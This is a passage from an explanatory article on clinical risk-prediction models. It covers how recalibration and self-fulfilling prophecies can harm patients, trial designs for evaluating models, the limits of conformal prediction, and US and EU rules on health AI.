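Suppose a model correctly reports that a group of patients has a 15% risk of a blood clot if untreated. A drug prevents 80% of clots and does harm equivalent to an 8% risk of a clot, so the treatment threshold is 10%. The hospital treats all of these patients, and 3% have a clot. The model now seems to overestimate risk fivefold. If the hospital recalibrates it on these outcomes, it will report a 3% risk for the next such patients, who will go untreated, and 15% of them will have a clot. The mistaken recalibration leaves each of them worse off by the equivalent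 of a 4% risk of a clot.

A harmful model can also look right. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves treatment for patients with good predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped. With invented numbers:

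| Tumour growth | Survival when everyone was treated, and as predicted | Treated under the new policy | Survival under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 60% | Yes | 60% |
| Fast | 40% | No | 25% |

If the two groups are equally large, the AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because their outcomes now differ more, but 15 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. A calibration check would reveal that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for these patients and only 25% survive. But if the centre responded by recalibrating the model, it would still withhold treatment from the wrong patients, even though the model would then fit the centre's data perfectly.

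A similar loop could arise in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that rules out venovenous ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the model excludes people who have had a stem-cell transplant, fewer of them survive, which seems to confirm the prediction. The hospital would not notice if the machine later improved enough to save them.

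Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simple setting, where there are two groups of patients in fixed proportions and the earlier policy treated either everyone or no one.

| Earlier policy | Patients treated with the model | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | Those at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Those at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
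| Treat everyone | Those with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat no one | Those with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |

The radiotherapy example is in the third row. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a way to check afterwards whether a model did harm, and do not recommend it as a substitute for proper evaluation.

In the same setting, they prove that if a model is calibrated on past data and stays calibrated once it guides treatment, then for each type of patient either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the predicted outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions, which seems too strong when treatment has side effects. If a model leads doctors to stop giving a drug that prevented nothing, the event stays as common as before, but each patient avoids the drug's side effects, which are 1 unit of harm in the running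 example. The conclusion also does not carry over to diagnosis, where a correct report of cancer remains correct however much the surgery helps. For a preventive treatment that works, though, a hospital should expect fewer events among newly treated patients than the model predicted.

### Estimating risk without treatment

One remedy is a model that predicts the risk each patient would face without treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that building one requires either large, high-quality randomised trials with detailed patient data, or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Ordinary records are probably too incomplete, because doctors often treat patients for reasons they don't write down.

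If most patients above the threshold receive treatment, the hospital also has to estimate their risk without treatment from their outcomes with it, then check the predictions against that estimate. In the clot example, 3% of treated patients have a clot and the drug prevents 80% of clots, so the untreated risk is 3%/0.2, or 15%. This estimate depends heavily on the drug's effectiveness. If the drug prevents 70% of clots, the untreated risk is 10%, and if it prevents 90%, the risk is 30%.

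Misjudging a treatment's effect distorts the estimate of untreated risk less when the treatment is weaker. For a drug that prevents 25% of events, misjudging the effect by a fifth in either direction gives an estimated untreated risk between 3.8% and 4.3%. This may explain why the errors were small in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which tested assumed statin effects that were off by up to 20%. For men already taking statins, the average calibration error stayed between 2.1 and 2.6 percentage points.

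Another option is to give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, as *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests for decisions about stopping treatment, but this leaves the model with less data to learn from.

### Randomising who sees the reports

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomised trial the best test of whether a model is safe to use. The hospital chooses at random which clinicians see the reports, then compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. The trial measures whether patients do better, not e itself, and patients' outcomes also depend on how often clinicians reject good reports and accept bad ones.

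Such a trial needs about 3,800 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the event rate from 12% to 10%. It needs even more because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes. If each doctor sees 100 patients and the correlation between those patients' outcomes is just 0.02, the trial needs about three times as many. Saelmans and colleagues found no pragmatic randomised trials of the models in their review. Comparing outcomes before and after the model's introduction is cheaper, but any other change in care over the same period can distort the result.

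Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test that asks only whether predictions affect outcomes. Before anyone deploys a model, researchers assign predictions at random and compare what happens in the two groups. If s is the sum of the two outcome rates and d is the difference between them, the number needed in each group is about

3.84 × (2s − s²)/(2d²).

The test needs at least 44 patients per group to detect a difference between rates of 15% and 3%, about 1,000 for 15% and 12%, and about 9,500 for 15% and 14%. With these minimum numbers, it would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detection takes roughly twice as many patients. Random predictions would also give doctors false information about some patients, and Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge that such tests may be unethical in healthcare. A hospital could avoid this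 by randomly showing or hiding the model's actual report.

If patients consent, the hospital can also randomise treatment. The best candidates are patients whose range of possible risks includes the threshold, because nobody yet knows which action is better for them. If 200 patients with a reported risk of 15% go untreated, the hospital can estimate their untreated risk to within about 5 percentage points. This lowers the total payoff by 100 units if the reported risk is correct.

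### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a different guarantee, which holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong. The clinician receives a list of possible diagnoses, and the list includes the correct one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. Hullman and colleagues describe the common version, which works as follows:

1. The hospital sets aside some patients with known diagnoses whose records played no part in training the model. Suppose there are 99.
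2. For each patient, it calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
3. It ranks the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cutoff.
4. For a new patient, it scores every possible diagnosis in the same way and lists those at or below the cutoff.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the score of their correct diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The list includes the correct diagnosis if its score is among the lowest 90, so it has at least a 90% chance of being included. A poor model still meets the guarantee, but its lists are longer.

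Suppose the cutoff is 0.85, so the list includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For the earlier patient with chest discomfort, it would contain gastroesophageal disease, musculoskeletal pain and acute coronary syndrome, but omit aortic dissection, the most dangerous of the five causes. The guarantee counts every omission equally, however dangerous the missing diagnosis. This matters because, in interviews that Hullman and colleagues cite, clinicians described using such lists to rule out critical conditions.

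The 90% is an average over patients. The lists could include the correct diagnosis for 95% of 900 patients and for only 45% of another 100. Hullman and colleagues note that some applied papers wrongly describe the guarantee as personalised. Some versions guarantee coverage within chosen groups, but they need more data. The 90% is also an average over the samples that the hospital might have set aside. With a sample of 99 patients, the share it achieves could easily be anywhere from 83% to 95%. The guarantee fails if new patients differ from the earlier ones, unless the hospital knows enough about the change to reweight the old data or keeps adjusting the cutoff as outcomes arrive.

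For a yes-or-no condition, the list provides very little information. Shen and colleagues point out that it contains both answers unless one of them is nearly certain. Suppose every patient receives a calibrated report of 15%. At 90% coverage, every patient's list is "ill or healthy". At 80% coverage, every list is "healthy", which is correct for 85% of patients, but if the treatment threshold is 10%, the hospital should treat them all. The hospital would have made the right decision using the 15% probability, which the list omits.

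Hullman and colleagues describe a proof that a clinician who has only the list, and wants the best worst-case payoff, should choose the action with the best worst result among the listed outcomes. When the list contains both answers, the AI's estimate has no effect on the decision, which is the case Manski warned about. Conformal methods are more useful for quantities such as a dose or a length of stay, where the output is a range of numbers. For example, *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) uses them to plan an online grocer's stock.

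### What American and European rules require

American rules have required developers to disclose some of the information a hospital needs. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports that since January 2025, certified health-record software that includes a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. These include the intended patients, how the developer validated the tool, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Developers also had to apply risk management, but the rules set no minimum standard of calibration.

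The US government is removing these requirements through a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), from ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme. Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, so the older duties still formally apply in early December. ONC argues that the change will give developers more time to support the particular needs of healthcare providers. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the rule eliminates the "model cards" that carried the information.

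The US Food and Drug Administration's separate guiding principles for AI in medical devices mention monitoring after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that this monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance, which would not protect patients from a model like the one in the radiotherapy example. They also note that the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI in the development and use of medicines recommends monitoring only predictive performance.

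The European Union's AI Act imposes stricter rules on "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components of products. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. An amendment has postponed the high-risk rules, and those for AI in regulated products will not apply until 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* briefing, updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the planned technical standards on how to comply had been published, and it covers quality management.

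A hospital that buys a model in the meantime can make disclosure a condition of the contract. It needs to know how many patients were in each group of reports, how many of them had the condition, whether doctors saw the reports, and which patients received treatment. An overall AUROC is not enough to establish the error bound.
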